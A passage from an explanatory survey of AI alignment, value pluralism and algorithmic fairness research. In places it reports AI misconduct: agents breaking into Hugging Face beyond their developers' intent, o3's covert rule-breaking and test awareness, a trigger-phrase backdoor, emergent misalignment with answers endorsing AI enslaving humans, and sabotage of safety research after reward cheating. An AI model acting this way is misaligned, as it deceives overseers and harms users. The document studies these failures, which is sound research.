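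Ren and colleagues criticised tests rather than motives, and by their standard the August study does fairly well. Its agents changed existing models with brief training and could not copy a stronger model, so the gains are unlikely to come from greater general ability. The check on capability can't rule out that explanation, because it rejected only methods that made a model less capable. A method can meet Ren's standard and still have commercial value, since customers also want a model that doesn't deceive them or leak their data.

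The companies' public commitments are harder to test. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can verify the new one, and that products kept coming out. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. But the same critic accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because its October prospectus reported a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

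A deeper objection, from the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic can lead by example only by staying near the front, which pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety practices. He believes those practices are still far from adequate, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Recruits and customers may well have made other companies more careful, but that does not show whether the benefit outweighed the harm of a faster race.

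Independent evaluators could settle some of these disputes by checking when training starts and what the reassigned staff do. Amodei himself says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. According to thezvi, however, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

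## What do alignment researchers outside the companies aim to do?

AI companies study alignment on the models they have, and a good result helps them justify building the next one. Many researchers in non-profits, universities and government want a reason to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be safe. Some look for that reason in mathematics, and others try to design systems with safety guarantees. Another group measures what current models can do, or experiments on them to learn how misalignment arises.

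### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. ARC wants to use the numbers inside a model to calculate how often it will do something catastrophic. The usual method is sampling, or running the model on many inputs and counting the failures, but this can miss rare catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a hypothetical example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, so a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, too rarely to observe by sampling. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results.

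ARC doesn't expect people to find such structure by reading a network. It thinks a full explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read, so it wants an algorithm that can use one. Its basic technique is to calculate, layer by layer, how the network's possible values are distributed. Suppose a unit receives a random number from a standard bell curve, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 3,400 random inputs to get a typical error of 0.01. The next layer combines many such outputs, so the algorithm calculates their averages, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve, then repeats the process for the next layer.

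*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. For the same amount of computation, the method was more accurate than sampling, sometimes by a factor of over 100, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. In earlier tests on small trained language models, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that analysed the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause the rare output.

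The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes eventually to watch a model being trained, record structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks the behaviour of neural networks very probably has explanations, but that the chance of finding them being practical is less than 50%. He considers the work worthwhile because he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. These are guesses about his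 own project. He thinks that if it is going to fail, ARC may well find out within a year.

### A safety argument with gaps marked

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, starts with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team sketches the safety case that a proposed method would need, identifies the steps nobody can yet support, and tries to interest other researchers in working on them.

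*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains it by debate, with an equally capable system pointing out flaws in its answers. The argument that the AI is safe makes four claims:

1. Training has made the AI good at debate.
2. An AI that is good at debate gives mostly honest answers.
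3. It stays about as honest in use, because training continues.
4. The work can tolerate some dishonest answers.

The fourth claim restricts where the argument applies. The mathematical guarantee is that the AI answers honestly in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is 1%, an AI that answers 10,000 questions may lie in 100 of them. That error rate could be acceptable if sabotaging a project would take hundreds of false results, but not if one answer could let the AI escape. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists such high-stakes uses among its open problems.

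The second claim, debate's basic assumption that lies are harder to defend, is also in doubt. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate, because the honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere. Geoffrey Irving, who had hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that researchers still have no good solution to this problem.

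### Resolution's case for theory

Irving was AISI's chief scientist until 2026, when he founded the non-profit Resolution, first called Sequent. His co-founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how networks learn. In its founding post, Resolution claimed that, before a superintelligence is trained, the companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence that things will go well.

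The companies' evidence all comes from models that people can still largely supervise. Many possible models would behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere. Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers remained free of racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

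Irving and Dario Amodei were already arguing at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Amodei expected that it would. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks the companies rely on this too much. He expects an abrupt change somewhere between human-level and superhuman AI, and all existing data come from before that point.

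He describes three ways to "buy the future", meaning to learn about superintelligence before it exists. The first, which the companies mainly use, is to study the most advanced models available. The second is to design a small experiment around an obstacle researchers expect to meet later. The third is to write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask whether a training method would work on it. Resolution plans to do the second and third. For example, Timaeus's mathematics might show when during training a model's character is easiest to change, and research on scalable oversight might show what to change it to.

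Irving's objection to the companies is sound, but theory also depends on an unproven step. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to move real practice as close to those assumptions as possible. It says it will not try to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. Its case is therefore strongest as an argument for having both kinds of evidence, since one may reveal a flaw that the other misses.

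### Systems that come with guarantees

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He wants to build "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. It would hold many theories of how the world works and weigh them by how well they fit the data:

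P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose a theory with a probability of 90% implies that an action is harmless, and a rival theory with a probability of 10% implies that it would certainly cause disaster. An AI that relied only on the more likely theory would go ahead. Scientist AI would report a 10% risk, and the guardrail would block the action if the limit were, for example, 1%. The main weakness is that Scientist AI can give a wrong estimate with high confidence if none of the theories it considers is close to the truth. Carey found the same weakness in Russell's uncertain robots.

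Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims to provide mathematical guarantees that what an AI produces is safe. It combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe there, and a verifier. For example, an AI might design a controller for a power grid and supply a proof that the voltage will stay within limits with a stated probability. The verifier would check the proof, and engineers would use the controller only if the proof passed. They would not need to trust the AI or understand how it found the design. But the guarantee covers only the modelled grid, so a storm or an attack that the model leaves out could still cause the real grid to fail.

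### Measuring ability and deception

Other independent groups supply evidence about models that exist now. Beth Barnes's METR began as ARC's evaluation team in 2022 and became a separate non-profit in December 2023. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take over a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

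P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The horizon h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds at 20% of four-hour tasks. In March 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. The method needs tasks that the model often fails, and these become slow and expensive to create as models improve.

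A long horizon shows that a model could carry out a long plan, but not that it would choose a harmful one. METR also studies what models choose to do. In August 2026 it reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Some had recognised that the attack went beyond what their developers intended, but continued. One agent's stated reason was that the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

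Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden objective. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to train models to recognise and avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In Apollo's tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them.

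### What insecure code taught a chatbot

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, chosen before testing, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

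Betley and colleagues trained other copies of the model to find out what had caused this:

- A copy trained on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code was not enough.
- A copy trained on the same insecure code, after users had asked for it for a computer security class, also stayed aligned.
- A copy trained to comply with harmful requests obeyed many more of them, but seldom gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions.

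The security class is the most informative comparison because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so auditors who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

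Later work supports this explanation. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to characters, or "personas". Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened a pattern associated with morally dubious characters. Suppressing that pattern reduced the misalignment, and so did further training on a few hundred good examples. Another team, which included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, found that training produces a general tendency to behave badly more easily than a tendency to give bad advice only about medicine, and that the general tendency is more stable. That November, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the sabotage, much as saying the code was for a security class had prevented misalignment in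 the earlier experiment.

Researchers learned all of this without building a superintelligence, which supports Christiano's view that people can learn from failures in weaker systems. The findings also support Irving's distrust of generalisation, because few people would have predicted that insecure code would have this effect.

### Can AI do the research?

Many alignment researchers now hope to hand much of their work to AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Irving is a co-author, and the whole team worked at AISI.

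They are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable model. Anthropic's automated researchers, by contrast, worked on faults that existing tests could score. On harder tasks, the mistakes that survive training and review will be those that people are worst at spotting. AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested.

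Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and then ten studies all find no scheming. If each study had an independent 50% chance of missing a schemer, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, such as the persona explanation of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the studies would clear any model. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, although no single study contains a mistake. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions and blind spots.

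Other sciences correct such errors over time. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments helped persuade them otherwise. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that the problem is insoluble, and they suggest, for instance, giving AI systems completed research projects too recent to be in their training data, so that people can compare the systems' judgements with known results.

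Resolution is nevertheless investing heavily in automation. It expects superintelligence within a few years, perhaps too soon for people to do the work unaided. AI has become much better at programming and mathematics, and in 2026 it disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Resolution also thinks theory is easier to automate safely than experiments alone, because researchers can check a theory both by trying to prove it and by testing it, which gives them two chances to catch an error.

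This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues. A proof can show that a theorem is true, but not that it is the right theorem to prove, and choosing the theorem takes the kind of judgement they worry about. Resolution acknowledges the problem and says it is not confident that automation will work in time. It plans to have experienced researchers choose directions, and to study how automation fails while trying to make it succeed. This is a defensible gamble given the timetable Resolution expects, but it makes progress depend on those researchers' limited attention.

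### Neither solvable nor sufficient?

Großmann (2026) raises a broader objection that applies to all these programmes. In *AI alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient*, he argues that people cannot solve alignment once and then stop worrying about it. He claims that alignment has no fixed target, because human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. He adds that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, and that individually aligned systems can still do harm together.

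The lack of a fixed target matters less here than it does for attempts to teach a machine everything people value. AISI's debate work aims at honesty, and ARC mainly wants to avoid catastrophes. People who disagree about much else can agree that an AI should not falsify research or seize power. Still, any system that predicts harm, as Bengio's guardrail would, depends on having the relevant facts. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps to improve a protein interaction for a medicine, and a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. A guardrail could not have taken this discovery into account.

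To support his claim about guarantees, Großmann cites proofs that no general procedure can check every possible AI system efficiently, or in some cases at all. These proofs concern the worst case, and he accepts that narrow problems may be solvable. They don't rule out Safeguarded AI's approach, in which the AI has to supply a proof with its design, since checking a given proof is far easier than analysing an arbitrary program. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as its model of the world, which is a serious limit outside settings like a power grid. He also points out that a system that fails once in a million uses will fail 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. ARC wants to estimate how likely rare failures are for much the same reason.

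His last claim applies to every programme in this section. An honest, obedient AI could help thousands of people submit comments to a public consultation, overwhelming the officials who have to read them. No proof about the AI would reveal this problem, because the AI did nothing wrong. But the researchers running these programmes mostly want to prevent loss of control, and a method that did so would be valuable even if it left other problems unsolved. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control. He fears that waiting for a complete solution will delay other measures, and wants people to keep monitoring AI after its release and to make institutions more resilient.

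## Whose values should a system be aligned with?

People disagree about what a chatbot should say about abortion and what a care robot should do when a patient refuses her medicine. Some researchers therefore hold that choosing the values is as much part of the alignment problem as getting a system to follow them.

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, took up this question before alignment was a field. In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described two basic approaches and ways of combining them. In the top-down approach, engineers choose a moral theory or set of rules and program it in. A care robot programmed never to override a patient's refusal would also obey a patient who refused because she was delirious. In the bottom-up approach, engineers let the robot learn from examples of good behaviour, so somebody has to decide which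 nurses set a good example. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) and found that researchers still often cite these ideas.

Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman and colleagues, who work on autonomous agents in Barcelona, start with a value that someone has already chosen and ask which rules promote it. In *Value alignment: a formal approach* (2021), they treat a value as a preference between states of the world. A rule fits the value if following it tends to move the world to more preferred states. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same definition. Suppose the value is equality, and a step that narrows the gap between rich and poor counts as +0.4 while a step that widens it counts as −0.2. Without a tax, three successive steps all widen the gap, so the average is −0.2. With a tax, two of the three narrow it,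 so the average is (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2. A designer can use these averages to compare taxes, but not to decide how much equality should count against, say, personal gain.

### Six things to align with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gave the best-known account of why that choice matters. He distinguished six possible targets for alignment. Suppose a landlord tells an AI assistant to fill his flat by Friday.

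| Align with his | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Accepts the first applicant | He wanted someone who would pay the rent |
| Intentions | Looks for the reliable tenant he had in mind | He may intend something harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Copies his past choices | He has always turned away one ethnic group |
| Informed preferences | Chooses as he would if he knew the facts and reasoned well | He may still want to discriminate |
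| Interests | Does what is objectively best for him | Overcharging a desperate family may be good for him |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do | People disagree about what that is |

Gabriel draws on the economist Amartya Sen for another objection to aligning AI with people's preferences. People who have had few opportunities often learn to want little, so an AI that gives them only what they want would preserve that injustice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

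Gabriel prefers values because moral principles can combine the other targets. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, the assistant would do as the landlord wishes unless that harms someone else. But somebody must then choose the principles. Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not solve this problem, because reasonable people would still disagree and no evidence would persuade them all. Building one morality into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who don't share it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moralities could each accept for their own reasons.

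Human rights are one candidate. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, and others because rights have reduced suffering. However, the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and give an AI little guidance about what it should do. Codes of AI ethics seem to offer more guidance. A 2019 survey of 84 codes found them converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but the codes often defined these principles differently. Few of them came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

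Gabriel also considers John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want some human control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The method is fair to everyone in principle, but a philosopher has to guess what the imaginary people would choose.

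### When majorities go in circles

The remaining option is to ask real people and combine their answers, which is the subject of social choice theory. Suppose users ask a chatbot whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. Its developer can have it take a side, set out both sides or decline to answer, and asks three people to rank these policies:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
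|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Take a side | Both sides | Decline |
| Ben | Both sides | Decline | Take a side |
| Chloe | Decline | Take a side | Both sides |

Ana and Chloe prefer taking a side to setting out both sides. Ana and Ben prefer setting out both sides to declining. Ben and Chloe prefer declining to taking a side. Whatever the developer does, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

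RLHF hides the problem because its reward model gives every answer a single score, and single scores cannot represent preferences that go in a circle. If people compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, when the real split is two to one. If they compare "take a side" with "both sides" more often than the other pairs, "take a side" gets the highest score. The developer's choice of which pairs to show can therefore change which answer scores highest, even when nobody's opinion has changed.

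Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Any rule that always turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking must have at least one of three serious defects: it can override a unanimous preference, it can let a third option change the order of two others, or it gives one person all the power. The theorem doesn't mean that cycles are common, and on many questions people's rankings will be compatible enough for majority voting to produce a consistent group ranking.

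Asking people for scores instead of rankings avoids the theorem, but one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. The developer must also decide how to combine the scores, which is a moral choice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of formulas that runs from maximising the average score to maximising the lowest score. If three people give one answer 90, 90 and 15, and another answer 60 each, the first wins on the average, 65 to 60, and the second wins on the lowest score, 60 to 15.

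### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues object that ordinary RLHF treats disagreement as noise around an average preference. They want models that can represent different values, and distinguish three ways to do it. Asked whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die, a model could be:

- Overton pluralistic: it sets out all the reasonable positions in one answer. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable.)
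- Steerably pluralistic: when a user asks for a Catholic or a libertarian view, it gives that view faithfully.
- Distributionally pluralistic: if 70% of a chosen population would say yes, it says yes 70% of the time.

Each suits a different use. The third would help a researcher who wants to test a survey, but a patient seeking advice should not get an answer chosen at random. Each also leaves a choice open. Someone has to decide which positions are reasonable, and including too many makes bad arguments look respectable. A model told to speak for a group may produce a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can change its answer when given a group's name without representing that group faithfully.

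Sorensen and colleagues also found that alignment training may make models less representative. They measured the distance between models' and people's answers to opinion surveys, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 after it. The distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was only 0.26. The distance from people's answers grew for almost every model they tested, though these were small or early models answering multiple-choice questions. Developers can also train for pluralism directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to teach a single small model to present several perspectives.

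### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a constitution for a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275.

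The researchers chose rules that had support in both of two groups, rather than simply the most popular rules overall. Software sorted the participants into the groups by how they had voted, and each rule's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. For example, if 95% of one group and 40% of a group half its size supported a rule, about 77% of participants would agree with it, but it would score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A rule supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

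They then trained one model on each constitution. The publicly guided model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and the two models did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the publicly guided model tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, since neither group could outvote the other. But it protects only the groups the software finds. If the software finds two groups, a religious minority of 3% spread across both has no more protection than in an ordinary vote.

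Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether the model followed its new rules. The most useful follow-up, *C3AI* (2025), tested this for constitutional training more generally. Principles that describe what a model should do matched people's preferences best, but the trained models followed prohibitions better. Members of the public who write rules may therefore favour the kind that training instils less well.

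*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected opinions from a wider range of people, recruiting 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and said what they wanted from AI. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the favourite. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can check how choosing different people would change the result.

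Most participants in PRISM thought it important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether it should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54. What they said they wanted in the survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing one model over another. A constitution relies on what people say they want, while RLHF relies on what they choose, so the two methods could produce different values from the same people. PRISM is limited because its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

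Some researchers now simulate people instead of consulting real ones. PERSONA, a 2025 dataset described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), has 1,500 synthetic users. Simulation is cheaper, but it leaves out real participants who could object if they were misrepresented.

### Many people, many systems

Combining opinions in advance does not stop people from pursuing conflicting aims with the finished systems. Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila made this point in their 2020 agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They noted that most technical safety research was about one person or one united institution delegating work to one AI system. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the same criticism of alignment research.

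Critch and Krueger argue that this situation would not last. Once somebody has a powerful system that does what they want, outsiders will try to gain a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies for profit, and rivals will build their own systems. Many people will then be using many systems, which can do harm even if every system serves its owner perfectly. For example, two fishing companies with obedient AIs may deplete fish stocks faster than they would have without AI.

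Critch and Krueger's main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs owned by competing firms interacted and share prices collapsed within minutes. A more hopeful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Critch and Krueger do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they recommend preparing technical methods for many parties in advance, such as ways to share control of a system. This seems wise, because an event as fast as the flash crash would leave no time to negotiate an agreement like the Montreal Protocol.

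### What counts as a value?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, object that much of this research does not specify what values are. Of the 94 papers on value alignment they read, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. They think this commits researchers to a picture borrowed from economics, in which each person has fixed preferences and tries to satisfy them as far as possible.

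These percentages should be read with care. The sample consists of papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training models on human preferences or feedback, so it was bound to contain many papers that use preferences. The readers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, not much better than chance.

Researchers have two good replies to this objection. The first is that some of them, including Gabriel and Sierra's group, do offer definitions. McKinlay and colleagues, who also found many definitions shallow or missing, propose treating value alignment as a continuing process in which people and machines express values, apply them in different situations and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. The second is that someone who designs a better training algorithm may not need a definition. But the algorithm still learns from somebody's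 judgements. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper was unusually explicit about whose judgements it used, stating that the model was aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own contractors and researchers. If other researchers were as explicit, they would answer much of the objection.

### Steering first?

Many in the safety community think the discussion is premature, because the choice of values doesn't matter until people can reliably make a system follow any values at all. Smart and colleagues quote the Superalignment team's paper on weak-to-strong training, which has a passage headed "No need to solve human values". The team assumed that it could align an automated researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling philosophical questions about values. Critch and Krueger similarly focused on human extinction because people can agree to avoid it more easily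 than they can agree on what benefits humanity.

Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it suits a utilitarian who wants the greatest happiness overall better than someone who believes in rights that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. The method could therefore limit which values anyone can load later.

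The evidence since then is mixed. Huang and colleagues used the same method to train models on two different constitutions, and the models behaved differently, as the simple thesis predicts. But *C3AI* found that models learn prohibitions more easily than positive duties. If that holds, the method favours some values over others.

The choice of values already matters for existing models, because developers can steer them well enough to change how they treat people. The safety community is right that the choice would be irrelevant if a superintelligence were badly steered, but waiting to make it also carries a political risk. If engineers learn to control a very powerful system before people agree on what it should do, whoever owns it then will decide.

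## What does the research community on fairness and accountability aim to do?

Courts, employers and police forces already use AI systems whose owners have chosen what counts as a good decision. Fairness and accountability researchers study who is harmed when the owners choose badly, and try to give those people some say. They test commercial products, press companies to disclose how they build them, and sometimes argue that nobody should use a particular system.

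Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Montreal in December 2014. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a White House report warning that decisions based on big data could discriminate even if nobody intended it. They asked which mathematical definitions of fairness were meaningful, how to make programs that people could interpret, and how to test existing programs for compliance with a policy. After the workshop, Cathy O'Neil recalled on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else working on them.

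The workshop grew into a separate conference, which first met in New York in February 2018 and is now called FAccT. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had already founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to combine research on biased AI with art and campaigning. In 2017 Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study AI's effects on society.

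### A risk score in Florida

The community's best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, sold it to courts across the United States. In Broward County, Florida, defendants answered a questionnaire after their arrest, and the program scored them from 1 to 10. Judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

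In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the COMPAS program was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists had obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years.

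| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants: share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again: share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again: share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk: share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating, and white reoffenders were more likely than Black ones to get a low-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the last row was the right test, because a judge who sees a higher-risk rating wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended at similar rates.

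Both sides had their arithmetic right. ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting it hardly changed the error rates behind the accusation of bias.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict whenever one group has a higher reoffending rate, or base rate, than the other. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates higher risk. Then

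FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups have 1,200 people each, and 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the program rates as higher-risk reoffend, and the program misses 35% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffenders rated higher risk | 390 | 234 |
| Everyone rated higher risk | 650 | 390 |
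| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 260 of 600 | 156 of 840 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The program finds reoffenders equally well in both groups, and its ratings are equally reliable for both. But a person in group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a higher-risk rating as a similar person in the other group.

A court could equalise the false-positive rates by rating more people in group B higher risk. But if the program still missed 35% of reoffenders in group B, only 39% of that group's higher-risk ratings would be correct, compared with 60% of group A's. Judges would then have good reason to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race. Or the court could rate fewer people in group A higher risk. If 60% of group A's higher-risk ratings had to remain correct, the program would miss 72% of that group's reoffenders.

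In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability of reoffending. They wanted the probabilities to be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders.

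The conflict follows from a little algebra. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y that of non-reoffenders. With base rates of 50% and 30%,

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3.

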